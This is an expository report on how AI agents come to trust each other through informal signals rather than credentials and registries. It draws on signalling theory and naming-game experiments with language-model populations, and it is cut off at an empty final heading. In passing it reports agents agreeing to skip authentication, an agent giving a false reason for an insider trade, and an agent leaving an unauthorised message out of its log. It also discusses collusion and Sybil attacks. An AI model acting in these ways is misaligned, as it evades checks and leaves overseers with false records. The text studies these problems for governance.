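# Informal trust between AI agents outside the channels their designers built

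## How AI agents are meant to check each other, and what an informal channel is

Engineers have built official ways for AI agents to check each other, such as identities, credentials and registries. Trust between agents is informal when it relies on signals nobody built or approved for that purpose, such as a familiar name, another agent's recommendation or a habit that has spread through a group. An agent can run all of the official checks and still base its final choice on something else, and the people responsible for it may be unable to tell from its records.

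*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, defines an AI agent as a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) inside a software loop. The agent plans a step, acts with the tools it has, observes the outcome and repeats. The framework adds that verbs such as "plan" and "negotiate" describe a pattern of output and do not imply understanding or intent. The same applies to "trust" and "choose".

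Suppose a traveller asks such an agent to book three nights in Lisbon for under 600 euros. The travel agent is a program that cannot sell rooms itself, so it has to pass the job, along with the traveller's name and payment details, to a booking agent that another company runs. It has never dealt with any of the candidates. Picking one is a trust decision, meaning an agent's choice to rely on another agent, service or source when being wrong would cause some harm. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025), which compares the protocols agents use to deal with one another, likewise distinguishes trust from reliance on a predictable machine by the risk of being let down. It also ties trust to a specific task, so a booking agent may deserve trust to search for hotels but not to store a passport scan.

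People supervise some agents more closely than others. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, distinguishes four levels of autonomy, from agents that only advise to agents that run a whole portfolio unattended. At the "delegated" level, an agent makes a broad range of transactions within a policy, and people review the results periodically. The travel agent works at about that level, so nobody approves its choice before the payment goes through.

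### What the official channels offer

A sanctioned channel is one that designers or authorities built so that one party can check another. The travel agent has several, and would probably start with the agent card.

Google published the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 so that agents from different companies could hand each other work. The Agentic AI Foundation now hosts it. Each participating agent publishes a card, a short structured file that the A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A* describes as a digital business card. The booking agent's card lists its name and description, the organisation behind it, the address for requests, the login method and its skills. The travel agent can fetch the card from a fixed path on the booking agent's domain, look it up in a curated catalogue, or use one that a developer configured in advance. Cards were still rare in July 2026. In *Most Published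 Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, Lane (2026) probed 22,341 web hosts from a catalogue of software interfaces that month and found 65 providers that served one.

The card is an advertisement written by its publisher. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that no third party attests to the model behind the agent or to the agent's conduct, so a dishonest operator can publish any card it likes. A2A also keeps the other agent's model, memory, tools and plans hidden. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, calls the examples in the skills list closer to product copy than to documentation. The protocol gives skills no fixed meaning, so matching a task to an agent is, in Ghumare's words, "still a model call" unless a developer has written a routing table by hand. Even when the travel agent uses the official channel as its designers intended, a language model may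 therefore choose an agent by reading its advertisement.

A publisher can sign its card cryptographically. According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), the signature lets a client confirm that the card came from the domain it claims. The client must still decide whether the organisation behind the key should get the work, because a swindler who owns a domain can also sign a card for it.

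The travel agent can also check identity, meaning who or what it is dealing with. A person's identity rests on a persistent body, which an AI agent lacks. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four things that people call an agent's identity: the trained model, the agent as someone configured it (its instructions and its permissions to use tools), the particular process running on a server, and the authority someone has delegated to it. A successful check on any of these doesn't establish how the agent will behave. The same model can respond differently to the same input, an operator can run hundreds of copies under one name, and a hostile instruction hidden in a web page can redirect an agent mid-task while its credentials remain valid. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, compares the web's new identity layer to learning who is at the door, after which the householder must still decide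 whether to open it.

A credential is a signed statement by an issuer about who an agent is, whom it acts for or what it may do. For example, a hotel trade body might issue one to the booking agent, certifying it as a licensed seller. The travel agent checks the signature against the trade body's public key. If the signature is valid, the travel agent has good evidence that the trade body made the statement and that nobody has altered it since. The statement may still be out of date, or the trade body may have been careless. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) formally separates the identity credential, which covers who is acting and with what authority, from the document that holds evidence of reliability.

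Delegation means passing on authority, here from traveller to travel agent to booking agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes an emerging practice in which an agent proves who it is and what its user has permitted, and stays recognisable as an agent instead of logging in as the user. Each handover should narrow the permissions. Otsuka and colleagues find that existing tools manage one handover well, but that by the third or fourth no deployed protocol can prove which human authorised which action. Even a perfect chain of proof would show only that the traveller allowed someone to spend 600 euros on a hotel, not why the money went through this booking agent.

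Finally, a registry is a shared list where operators record their agents and others look them up, sometimes with ratings attached. By itself, an entry is evidence only that somebody registered the agent. A2A defines no standard registry. Reid and colleagues note that on the open internet there may be no party with the authority to issue identities to everyone. In that case, a registry covers only the agents whose operators chose to join.

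### Six models of trust

Hu and Rong group the reasons one agent might accept another into six models. Here is how each model applies to the booking.

| Model | What the travel agent relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | A credential, such as the trade body's certificate | Depends on the issuer and can lag behind behaviour |
| Claim | The booking agent's own card | Nobody has verified the contents |
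| Proof | Cryptographic evidence that an action or computation ran as specified | Expensive, and a harmful action can come with a valid proof |
| Stake | A deposit that the booking agent forfeits if it cheats | Works after the event, and only if someone detects the cheating |
| Reputation | Ratings from earlier customers | Slow to build, and open to fake reviews and discarded names |
| Constraint | Limits on the booking agent, such as a payment token good for one purchase | Contains the damage without measuring trustworthiness |

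Real protocols combine these models. Hu and Rong read A2A as relying mainly on claim and constraint, with briefs in the form of ordinary web certificates and access tokens. The Agent Payments Protocol, from Google, PayPal and others, adds a signed mandate that records what the user authorised, while ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard, adds public registries for identity, reputation and validation. Hu and Rong conclude that no single model is enough, and they would require proof and stake before high-impact actions and let reputation influence only ranking.

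Their caution about claims and reputation looks right, because both reward agents for managing appearances. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) argues that when agents report their own quality, it is rational for them to exaggerate, and work then goes to the most dishonest agents. Ratings from others are harder to fake, but *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) observes that an agent can still inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk jobs. For example, a booking agent that handles only large chain hotels could have a perfect record and still be bad at booking a guesthouse.

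### Signals nobody built for the purpose

Now suppose two booking agents remain. Both have signed cards, valid credentials and similar ratings, and the travel agent picks the one whose name resembles that of a famous booking site. The name is an informal trust signal, which is anything that influences a trust decision although nobody built or approved it for that purpose.

The name appeared on an official document, the card, but only as a label. Whether a signal is informal depends on how it is used. If the travel agent's owner had put the same name on a list of approved suppliers, following it would count as sanctioned. A web of trust, in which members vouch for each other by signature with no central issuer, can also be formal or informal. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes a designed version, in which agents issue one another signed credentials for specific skills. A network with the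 same structure that agents set up among themselves would be informal.

Informal signals can still be useful, since a famous name may well go with good service and agents need some way to choose when the official checks leave a tie. Cases where agents set the official check aside are more worrying. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports an experiment by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues in which language-model agents had credentials for authenticating each other but occasionally agreed to skip authentication.

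Informal trust comes in three degrees, and they differ in how many agents take part and in what holds the pattern in place.

A private shortcut is one agent's habit, such as the travel agent favouring familiar names or returning to whichever booking agent its memory file mentions. It mainly affects that agent's own users, and the agent's owner can end it by reconfiguring or replacing the agent. An experimenter can detect a shortcut by varying one cue at a time and seeing whether the agent's choice changes.

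A shared signal moves many agents in the same direction. AI travel agents at a hundred companies might all favour the same sort of name because their models learned from similar text, even if they never exchanged a message. They might also have developed a convention, one of several equally workable patterns, which each agent follows because it expects the others to. In either case, their mistakes stop cancelling out. Reid and colleagues describe a loop of this kind in reputation, where agents with good reputations attract more business, which further improves their reputations, regardless of their quality. To show that a signal is shared, a researcher needs evidence from a population of agents rather than from a single one.

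An institution has rules and some means of enforcing them. In a shadow institution, unofficial rules do the job of an official body, either alongside it or in its place. The travel agents would form one if they kept their own list of acceptable booking agents, refused any that no member had vouched for, and stopped answering members who dealt with outsiders. It could outlast every agent that founded it. Evidence of a shadow institution has to show that agents are penalized for breaking its rules, and a laboratory result about brand names falls far short of that.

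Official systems may push agents into informal channels. Otsuka and colleagues argue that any identity requirement strict enough to shut out untrustworthy agents will also shut out legitimate ones whose owners lack the resources to comply, and that these agents will keep operating in channels that logging and policy don't cover. Their argument is structural and they do not measure how often this happens, but the mechanism is plausible.

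### Attack and collusion

Informal trust can arise without an attacker, whereas an attack involves someone who wants the wrong booking agent to be chosen. In the standard case, described by Reid and colleagues, one party registers many identities, has them praise one another, and waits for a stranger to consult the ratings. These false identities are called Sybils. Ghumare mentions a cruder trick, a card that copies a trusted one and changes only the address for requests. Sybil attacks and informal trust are still linked, because false supporters are useful only where agents treat the number of supporters as a reason to trust.

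Collusion is harder to define because researchers disagree about what it includes. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) defines it as secret coordination between agents that departs from the designer's rules and benefits the agents to the detriment of others. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) discusses a broader definition that requires neither secrecy nor intent, on the grounds that the victim suffers either way, though the paper itself requires some communication, explicit or implicit. Tacit collusion extends the idea further. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes firms that cooperate only by watching and matching each other's moves, and simulated pricing programs that learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating.

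The most useful test for collusion is who gains. Two travel agents that both favour a familiar name gain nothing from each other's choice, so they are not colluding on any of these definitions. A ring of travel agents that steered customers to one another's booking partners at inflated prices would be colluding, and if it punished defectors it would also be a shadow institution. The categories can overlap because informal trust concerns how an agent came to rely on another, while collusion concerns who benefits and who loses.

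### What the log shows

The travel agent books with the familiar-sounding company, and the hotel turns out not to exist. The log accurately records the card, a valid signature, an unexpired credential, a payment within the limit and a booking at 14:02. But the rejected booking agent had passed the same checks, so those checks can't explain why the travel agent rejected it. Informal trust creates a governance problem because the log shows a valid credential but not what decided the choice.

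More logging of the usual kind would not help much. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, regulators in several jurisdictions are converging on automatic, tamper-evident records from which an investigator can reconstruct an agent's chain of decisions. A bare action log contains less. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) treats it as a record that an action occurred, when, and whether it was permitted, and examines questions this leaves unanswered, such as whether a delegated authority was still valid when it was used. It is even harder to tell from such a log why an agent preferred one authorised partner to another.

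If an investigator asked the travel agent why it acted as it did, it would give a fluent reason, such as the price or the ratings. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, warns that such a rationale is the agent's claim about why it acted, not a record of why. In the survey's sample record of an order for 1,000 Nvidia shares, the company's own systems document the mandate check and the desk head's approval. The stated reason, "Upgrade signals upside", is the only field that relies on the agent's word. The survey also cites a case in which an agent gave its manager a false reason for an insider trade.

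The rest of the log may also depend on the agent's word. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that, by default, the agent writes its own log and nothing else records each action. Suppose an agent sends two messages with permission and one without, and leaves the unauthorized one out of its log. An auditor couldn't tell it from an agent that sent only the two permitted messages by reading the log alone. If every message had to pass through an independent gateway, the gateway's record would show the missing message. It would also show the booking in Lisbon, but it would still contain nothing about the name.

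Consumer credit law in the United States already requires more than this. A lender must give the principal reasons for rejecting an applicant, and the consumer finance regulator stated in 2023 that lenders using AI cannot tick boxes on a sample form unless those boxes reflect the factors they actually relied on. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) reports that in a working deployment in regulated finance, no agent framework produced a record for each decision that could meet this duty without extra components. The travel agent's log would not meet it either, because "valid credential" was true of both candidates and was not the reason for the agent's decision about either one.

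## Theory: why agents would come to rely on informal signals

An employer hiring a stranger has much the same problem as the travel agent choosing a booking agent. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) models employers who cannot observe applicants' productivity and must go by what they can see, such as education, work history, race or sex. Spence uses "signals" for the attributes that applicants can change and "indices" for those they can't. Nearly everything visible about a software agent is a signal, since its operator can rewrite its name, description and tone. Spence observes that where people have weak incentives to be truthful in an official code, one has to look for other ways in which information gets across.

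### When a signal carries information

In Spence's numerical example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and another is worth 2. Reaching education level y costs the weaker workers y and the stronger ones y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches some level y* and 1 to everyone else, so reaching y* raises a worker's wage by 1. Weaker workers won't do so if y* is above 1, and stronger workers will if y* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly, even though education makes nobody more productive in this example. Education is informative only because it costs weaker workers more. If it cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer couldn't tell them apart.

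In *A general signalling theory*, Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2026) attribute honest signals to trade-offs rather than to costs or handicaps. A high cost alone doesn't make a signal honest, and honest senders can lose nothing by sending one, provided that dishonest senders would lose by it.

Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta applied signalling theory to trust in 2001. Beckert (2005), in *Trust and the Performative Construction of Markets*, writes that they distinguished the hidden qualities that make someone trustworthy, such as honesty, from the observable signs people use to judge trustworthiness. On their account, a sign is safe from imitation only if people with the quality can bear the burden of displaying it and opportunists can't.

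Agent cards fail this test. Mittal (2026) points out in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* that a card lists a skill as present or absent, with no field for how often the agent gets it right, so a reliable agent and an overconfident one publish the same card. Lemons are bad used cars. When buyers can't tell them from good cars, they offer an average price, and owners of good cars leave the market.

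An informal signal such as fame may do better. A booking site usually becomes famous by serving customers for years, and a swindler can't easily reproduce all the reviews and news stories that mention it. But anyone can choose a name that resembles the famous one, and an agent that responds to familiarity may not tell the two apart.

### A worked example

Suppose 80% of booking agents are honest and the rest take the money without reserving a room. The travel agent sees some sign and needs the probability that a booking agent displaying it is honest. By Bayes' rule, this is

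0.8h / (0.8h + 0.2d)

where h is the share of honest booking agents that display the sign and d is the share of dishonest ones that do.

An issuer that checks only that a company exists might give its credential to 95% of honest booking agents and 90% of dishonest ones. If 800 of 1,000 agents are honest, then 760 honest agents and 180 dishonest ones hold the credential, and seeing it raises the probability that an agent is honest from 0.80 to about 0.81. An informal cue, such as a name that comes up often in travellers' forums, might apply to 60% of the honest agents and 10% of the dishonest ones. Then 480 honest agents and 20 dishonest ones have it, and seeing it raises the probability from 0.80 to 0.96.

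Whether the difference matters depends on the stakes. Suppose a good booking is worth 100 euros more to the traveller than it costs, and a fraudulent one loses the full 600. The travel agent should then book only if the probability of honesty is above 6/7, or about 0.86. Relying on the credential alone would lose an average of 34 euros per booking, while relying on the cue would gain 72, so an agent that ignored the cue on principle would serve its user badly.

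Then the swindlers learn about the cue, and soon half of them have it. Now 480 honest booking agents and 100 dishonest ones have it, so an agent with the cue has about a 0.83 probability of being honest, and the average booking loses 21 euros. A travel agent that assumes the old rates still estimates 0.96 and keeps booking. Relying on the cue was reasonable at first but is now harmful, although neither the travel agent nor the credential has changed. If every swindler had the cue, the probability would fall to 0.71, which is worse than choosing at random.

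In Spence's model, employers hire people, see how they perform and revise their beliefs until the results stop contradicting them. The travel agent may not get this feedback, because it may keep no memory between jobs and the complaint about the missing hotel may go to a help desk. Spence also notes that if some kinds of applicant never enter a market, the employer gets no data that could correct a mistaken belief about them. In the example, 320 honest booking agents lack the cue, and a travel agent that never tries them can't find out that they are honest.

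*Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) models impostors and their targets as a game, and finds that the amount of mimicry in equilibrium depends on how much the targets care about catching mimics, whatever the mimics' own preferences. Moderately accurate checks can keep mimicry low even when the stakes are high, so a travel agent that never checks whether its cue still works should expect more of it. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) argues that reputation alone may not keep an agent honest if it can easily start again under a new identity, because the damage to its reputation need not be permanent.

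Signals matter less where trust is already justified. If a fraudulent booking lost only 300 euros, the threshold would be 0.75 and the travel agent could book without seeing any sign. *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2013) built a model with a similar threshold and tested it on people in the United Kingdom, Russia and Switzerland. Giving participants a way to signal did not raise the overall level of trust, and under some conditions lowered it. Przepiorka and Diekmann attribute this to the many participants who honoured trust despite having a selfish reason to cheat.

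### Why expectations strengthen a signal

So far the travel agent has used the cue because it tracks honesty. A cue can also become more influential simply because other agents use it. The standard account of how this works is David Lewis's 1969 theory of convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) illustrates it with two people who want to have dinner together at either Luigi's or Fabio's. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't, and neither cares which restaurant they choose.

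Lewis defines a convention as a regularity in how members of a group behave in a recurring situation, where it is common knowledge that:

- everyone conforms to it;
- everyone expects everyone else to conform;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes;
- everyone wants full conformity, as long as all the others, or all but one, conform;
- everyone would equally have wanted full conformity to some alternative, had the others been following that.

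The last condition makes a convention arbitrary, and the one before it keeps the convention going. Suppose a diner thinks the other person will be at Luigi's with probability q. Luigi's has an expected payoff of q and Fabio's has 1 − q, so the diner should choose Luigi's whenever q is above one half. If better food at Fabio's raises the payoff of meeting there to 1.5, Luigi's is still the right choice whenever q is above 0.6. A group can therefore stay with the worse option because each member correctly expects the others to.

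Lewis also analysed signals in this way. Suppose reliable booking agents can call themselves either "stewards" or "concierges", and travel agents can look for either word. Each side does best to choose the word the other has chosen. Once both settle on a word, it can become informative even if it had no connection with quality before. Expectations play a similar role in Spence's model, where any threshold between 1 and 2 would work and the employer's beliefs determine which one applies.

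However, a convention gives a word meaning without making it harder to copy. Swindlers gain by being mistaken for stewards, so they don't share the preferences that Lewis's definition requires, and they can use the word as easily as stewards can. Travel agents may also have reason to keep relying on the word after it has stopped indicating quality. If several are booking for the same wedding party and need to choose the same supplier, each does better to follow the word the others follow.

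Language-model agents probably could not fully meet Lewis's definition, which requires common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. But philosophers have criticized this condition for humans too, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Tyler Burge's argument that people can follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists. On a looser definition like Burge's, agents that reliably adjust to each other could have conventions regardless of what they understand.

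Lewis expected conventions to turn into norms, because people punish, reproach or distrust those who break them. Margaret Gilbert replied that rational agents could follow a convention without enforcing it. If Gilbert is right, AI agents could share a trust signal indefinitely without forming a shadow institution.

A single agent may be enough to form a convention. *Convention for One* (2026) argues that a person can have one with their future self, and gives the example of a woman who tips over her medicine bottle at night to show herself later that she has taken her pill. An AI travel agent that forgets each job does something similar if it leaves a booking agent's name in a memory file. The paper adds that personal conventions can contribute to group ones, so a shared signal could start as one agent's private convention.

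### Two routes to a shared signal

Agents can arrive at the same signal by adapting to what their partners choose or recommend. The outcome then depends on the group's history, so one group might settle on "steward" and another group of identical agents on "concierge". Laboratory studies test whether language models converge this way using the naming game, in which players score by choosing the same name as their partner.

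Alternatively, the agents may have had the same preference before they met. Models can acquire such a shared prior by learning from similar text. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested separate copies of the same model on games played once, without communication, and rotated the labels so that a habit of picking the first option couldn't explain the results. In one game, two copies independently choose option A and earn 3 and 2. Players who randomised according to the game's mixed Nash equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing only their own strategy, would average 1.2 each.

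A shared prior works best when the models are alike. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) studies focal points, Thomas Schelling's term for options that stand out enough for people to converge on them without talking. According to the paper, coordination between different models may fail if different things stand out to them. A hundred travel companies that all use one model would therefore be more prone to coordinate through a shared prior than a hundred that use a mixture of models.

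The two routes can look identical from outside, since either can end with most of the travel agents booking stewards. Monitoring would reveal only adaptation, which should leave some trace in the agents' messages or in the choices they could observe. If the agents shared a prior, an overseer who read every message would find no sign of influence because there was none. To detect a shared prior, a researcher would have to run the agents in isolation and see whether they still agree on the first choice. Repeating the experiment with fresh groups would also help, since adaptation can produce different outcomes, while a strong shared prior should produce the same one nearly every time. A weak prior might only bias the adaptation, in which case both routes would contribute.

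Some philosophers would hesitate to call the result of a strong shared prior a convention, because conventions are usually thought to be arbitrary. For Cailin O'Connor, the more likely an outcome was to emerge, the less arbitrary it is, so an outcome that was almost certain from the start is hardly arbitrary.

A shared prior also makes second opinions less useful. Suppose a travel agent asks three others whether a booking agent is reliable, and each is right 85% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. Mittal argues that agents with the same training data and prompts tend to fail on the same inputs. If they always fail together, the majority is right no more often than one agent alone. A swindler who discovers what persuades one model can also fool every company that uses it.

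### If the credential worked

All of this assumes that the official channels carry little information about conduct, and a designer could reasonably answer that the channels should be improved. Mittal proposes replacing the list of skills with a statement of measured reliability, such as 0.91 on a named benchmark, valid for thirty days. Callers could set test tasks whose answers they already know, and independent evaluators could publish signed results that anyone can reproduce. If agents lose more than they gain by faking competence, honest advertising becomes their best policy and callers can tell good agents from bad. Mittal's argument is analytical, with no new measurements, but it follows directly from Spence's condition.

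Suppose the earlier example had a better credential, held by 95% of honest booking agents, as before, but only 5% of dishonest ones. Suppose also that the forum cue is back to its original rates. If the cue and the credential are independent within each group, the probabilities of honesty are as follows.

| What the booking agent has | With the weak credential | With the strong credential |
|---|---|---|
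| Credential and cue | 0.96 | 0.998 |
| Credential only | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Cue only | 0.92 | 0.56 |

With the weak credential, a rational travel agent prefers a booking agent that has only the cue to one that has only the credential. With the strong credential, that preference reverses. The cue can still break a tie between two credentialed candidates, but following or ignoring it then carries little risk. Designers who want agents to respect credentials would therefore benefit from first finding out how many dishonest parties hold them.

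Mittal concedes that the remedy has limits. An evaluator and a provider can profit from colluding until callers have seen enough bad results, and some abilities are too expensive to test repeatedly, so callers have to trust the evaluator's word. Beckert raises a more general doubt. As sellers learn which signs win trust, they invest in producing them, and buyers face so many that it becomes harder to tell which ones mean anything. A credential might therefore need constant maintenance to stay strong.

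These views predict different outcomes if an issuer tightens a weak credential and tells every agent. If agents weigh evidence roughly as signalling theory describes, they should shift towards the credential at once and use the cue mainly to break ties. The case for better credentials implies the same result. If agents follow the cue by convention, they should keep following it for as long as they expect others to, and then switch more or less together. If they follow it because of a shared prior, that prior should keep influencing them, even when they work alone, until someone changes the model or its instructions.

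## Laboratory experiments: how language models settle on shared conventions

Groups of language models can agree on a convention that nobody gave them. Most of the evidence comes from the naming game. The names are arbitrary, so these experiments show how agents come to share a signal but can't show whether it is worth following.

### The naming game

The naming game dates to work by Luc Steels in 1995. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic version, which uses simple programs instead of language models. Each agent starts with an empty word list. At every step, a speaker and a listener are picked at random. The speaker says a word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the listener already has that word, the exchange succeeds and both agents delete all their other words. If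 not, the listener adds the word to its list.

Suppose the speaker has "steward" and "host", and the listener has "steward" and "concierge". If the speaker says "host", the listener adds it to its list and now has three words. If the speaker says "steward", both agents keep only "steward". Over many exchanges, the lists grow, begin to overlap and then shrink until everyone has the same one word, even though no agent sees the whole group or aims for group-wide agreement. The number of exchanges this takes grows roughly as N^1.5, where N is the number of agents, so a group four times as large needs about eight times as many exchanges.

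### Twenty-four agents and ten letters

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had language models play a version of the game. Two agents, paired at random from a group of 24, each choose one of ten letters at the same time. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't.

Before each choice, the model receives the rules and a record of the agent's last five interactions, including the letters both players chose and the points. The instructions describe a game between Player 1 and Player 2. They don't mention a population or that the partner changes. The researchers also shuffled the list of letters for every agent at every interaction, so a habit of picking the first one couldn't produce agreement.

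Each group consisted of copies of a single model: Llama 2, Llama 3 or Llama 3.1 from Meta, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. All four models reached consensus, three of them by about round 15. Each round gave an agent one or two turns on average. Llama 2, the least advanced model, took longer. Groups of 200 agents converged in a similar number of rounds.

The winning letter varied from run to run, but some letters won much more often than others. When the researchers offered the whole alphabet, groups always settled on A because the agents shared a prior preference for it, and individual agents overwhelmingly chose it before they had any memory. The standard pool of ten letters left out A. With that pool, individual agents running Claude or Llama 2 showed no detectable preference on their first choice, but groups of them still favoured particular letters.

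### How unbiased agents produce a biased group

To find out where the group's preference came from, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the pool to two letters, Q and M, and recorded how Llama 3.1 responded to each possible history. On its first choice, with no memory, the model picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with chance.

By its second choice, the agent remembers one interaction. It repeats its letter 99.4% of the time if the letters matched, and switches to its partner's letter 97.3% of the time if they didn't. Averaged over the four possible memories, the agent chooses M 48.7% of the time, again within the range of chance.

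The preference appears at the third choice. The table pairs each history with its mirror image, in which Q and M are swapped. "M–Q" means the agent played M and its partner played Q.

| History | Chance of M next | Mirror-image history | Chance of Q next |
|---|---|---|---|
| M–Q, then Q–M | 0.848 | Q–M, then M–Q | 0.451 |
| Q–Q, then Q–M | 0.936 | M–M, then M–Q | 0.841 |
| Q–M, then M–M | 1.000 | M–Q, then Q–Q | 0.996 |
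| M–M, then M–M | 0.999 | Q–Q, then Q–Q | 0.989 |

M has the advantage in every row, whereas the two numbers would be equal if the model treated the letters alike. The advantage is by far the largest after two failures. An agent that tried M and then Q goes back to M 85% of the time, but one that tried Q and then M goes back to Q only 45% of the time. With all eight histories weighted equally, agents choose M 56.3% of the time, and the two-failure histories account for nearly four fifths of the excess over 50%. This preference then grows because agents meet M more often, so more of their successes involve M, and they almost always repeat a success.

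This complicates the search for shared priors. Someone who tested these agents in isolation and looked only at their first choices would conclude that they had no preference. The model does have one, and a tester can reveal it without running a group by giving a single agent invented histories of past interactions. This is practical with two letters, since five remembered interactions allow only 1,024 histories, but ten letters allow ten billion.

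### Overturning a convention

A committed minority, a group of agents that always uses one option whatever the others do, can overturn a convention. The critical mass is the share of the population this group needs to bring everyone else over. Flint Ashery and colleagues cite theoretical models that put it between 10% and 40%, and an experiment with people that found about 25%.

In their own test, the researchers gave every ordinary agent a memory full of successes with one letter, then added committed agents that always played the other. They counted the convention as overturned once 95% of recent interactions succeeded again. The critical mass of committed agents ranged from 2% in Llama 3 (one agent in 48) to a 67% majority in Llama 2. Llama 3.1 groups that started on their weaker letter abandoned it without any committed agents.

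The extremes aren't strictly comparable, because the Llama 3 groups had 48 agents with a memory of three interactions, while the others had 24 agents with a memory of five. The difference between letters within a model is easier to interpret. It takes more committed agents to displace the letter a group would have preferred than to displace its rival. A single figure for how secure a group's conventions are would therefore mislead, because their security depends on which convention is in place and which one would replace it.

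### Do the models already know this game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the agreement is spontaneous. When two agents match, the program that runs the experiment cuts each agent's list of names to the matched one, as in the classic game. Barrie and Törnberg argue, among other things, that this rule biases later choices towards that name, which makes it trivial that the model picks it again.

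In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli argue that pruning is a standard part of the game and explains only how a pair comes to agree. Different pairs agree on different names at first, so the group would stay divided if every agent kept its first successful name.

Later experiments, which are more informative on this point than the reply, show that names can die out without pruning and that pruning does not guarantee consensus. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) gave agents only a record of recent interactions, with no pruning step. In the median run, the number of letters in use still fell from ten to three or fewer within about 200 interactions. De Nobili and colleagues kept the pruning but had a language model answer yes or no to each word as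 the listener. With the model phi3 on its least random setting, about seven words were still in use after 90,000 exchanges.

The more serious complaint is that the models may be reproducing a known result from accounts of such experiments in their training data, a problem called data leakage. Barrie and Törnberg showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled anything in social science. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, but fewer predicted how the game would converge.

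Flint Ashery and colleagues also asked the models whether the opponent was a single player or a whole population, and every answer was a single player. In their reply, the researchers argue that the models could hardly be acting out a known story about populations if they don't think they are in one. They add that agents reciting a memorised outcome would ignore a committed minority, and that Llama 3.1 would have had no reason to abandon an established letter on its own.

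Barrie and Törnberg show that the models have the relevant knowledge, but not that they use it. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) later found that whether a model recognised an experiment did not predict how it behaved. The reply makes it implausible that the models memorised the outcome, since no textbook predicts that M will prevail over Q in Llama 3.1. But the models could still have memorised a habit. An agent that has learned from game theory to repeat successes and copy its partner after failures would converge with others, and a committed minority could sway it too.

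In predicting whether AI travel agents will converge on a signal, the origin of the matching habit matters mainly because it affects where the habit will appear. Agents that match because they recognise a coordination game may not do so when booking a hotel, where nobody awards points for matching. Anagnou and Salge (2026) raise a similar concern in *In Search of Machine Normativity*. They accept that the agents' agreement counts as a norm, but point out that the experimenters supplied the incentive, so the result can't show which norms agents would form from their own tendencies.

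Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, told agents only that players repeatedly choose a label for the same thing, without mentioning a reward or any goal of agreement. The groups still converged, which shows that explicit payoffs aren't needed. But the wording suggests a shared naming task, so the experiment doesn't rule out that the agents recognized the task.

### Agreement from the first interaction

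Some groups agree too quickly to have negotiated. Bin Tareaf ran the game on twelve downloadable models, all small enough for one consumer graphics card, with 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five. Ten of the models usually formed a convention. Six did so within 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the test could detect one. Bin Tareaf kept the full record for five of those six, and in each, the first 20 interactions were all matches on the first name in the list. If two agents with empty memories chose at random, they would match on that name one time in a hundred.

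All the agents had seen the names in the same order. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own shuffled list, the five models needed 75 to 129 interactions, but they still settled on the same name as before. Bin Tareaf concludes that the agents shared a preference for the name itself, not its position. The delay suggests that position had also helped, by letting agents agree before they had any experience to learn from. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, converged in only two of three shuffled runs and took at least 14 times as long as before.

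The simple programs in the classic game took a median of 2,076 interactions to converge in the same setting. Even with shuffled lists, every model that converged was at least twice as fast. Both routes to a shared signal therefore seem to operate here, with a shared prior narrowing the options and adaptation completing the agreement. In practice, a registry that shows every travel agent the same candidates in the same order could create a consensus that looks like a judgement about quality.

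Small changes to the instructions had large effects. Phi-3 formed a convention in 90% of runs when a sentence described the agent's character, and in none when a table gave the same description. Llama 3.1, in a much smaller version than Flint Ashery and colleagues used, never formed one under the standard instructions but always did when told to be self-interested. So if a model doesn't form conventions in one setup, that is weak evidence that it won't in another.

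Bin Tareaf could estimate a critical mass for seven models, and none of the estimates fell in the range of 21% to 25% observed in people. Groups of agents running two of the models switched conventions at 20%, and groups running the other five needed 30% or more. Groups running two additional models never switched, even when 40% of the agents opposed the convention.

### The size of the group

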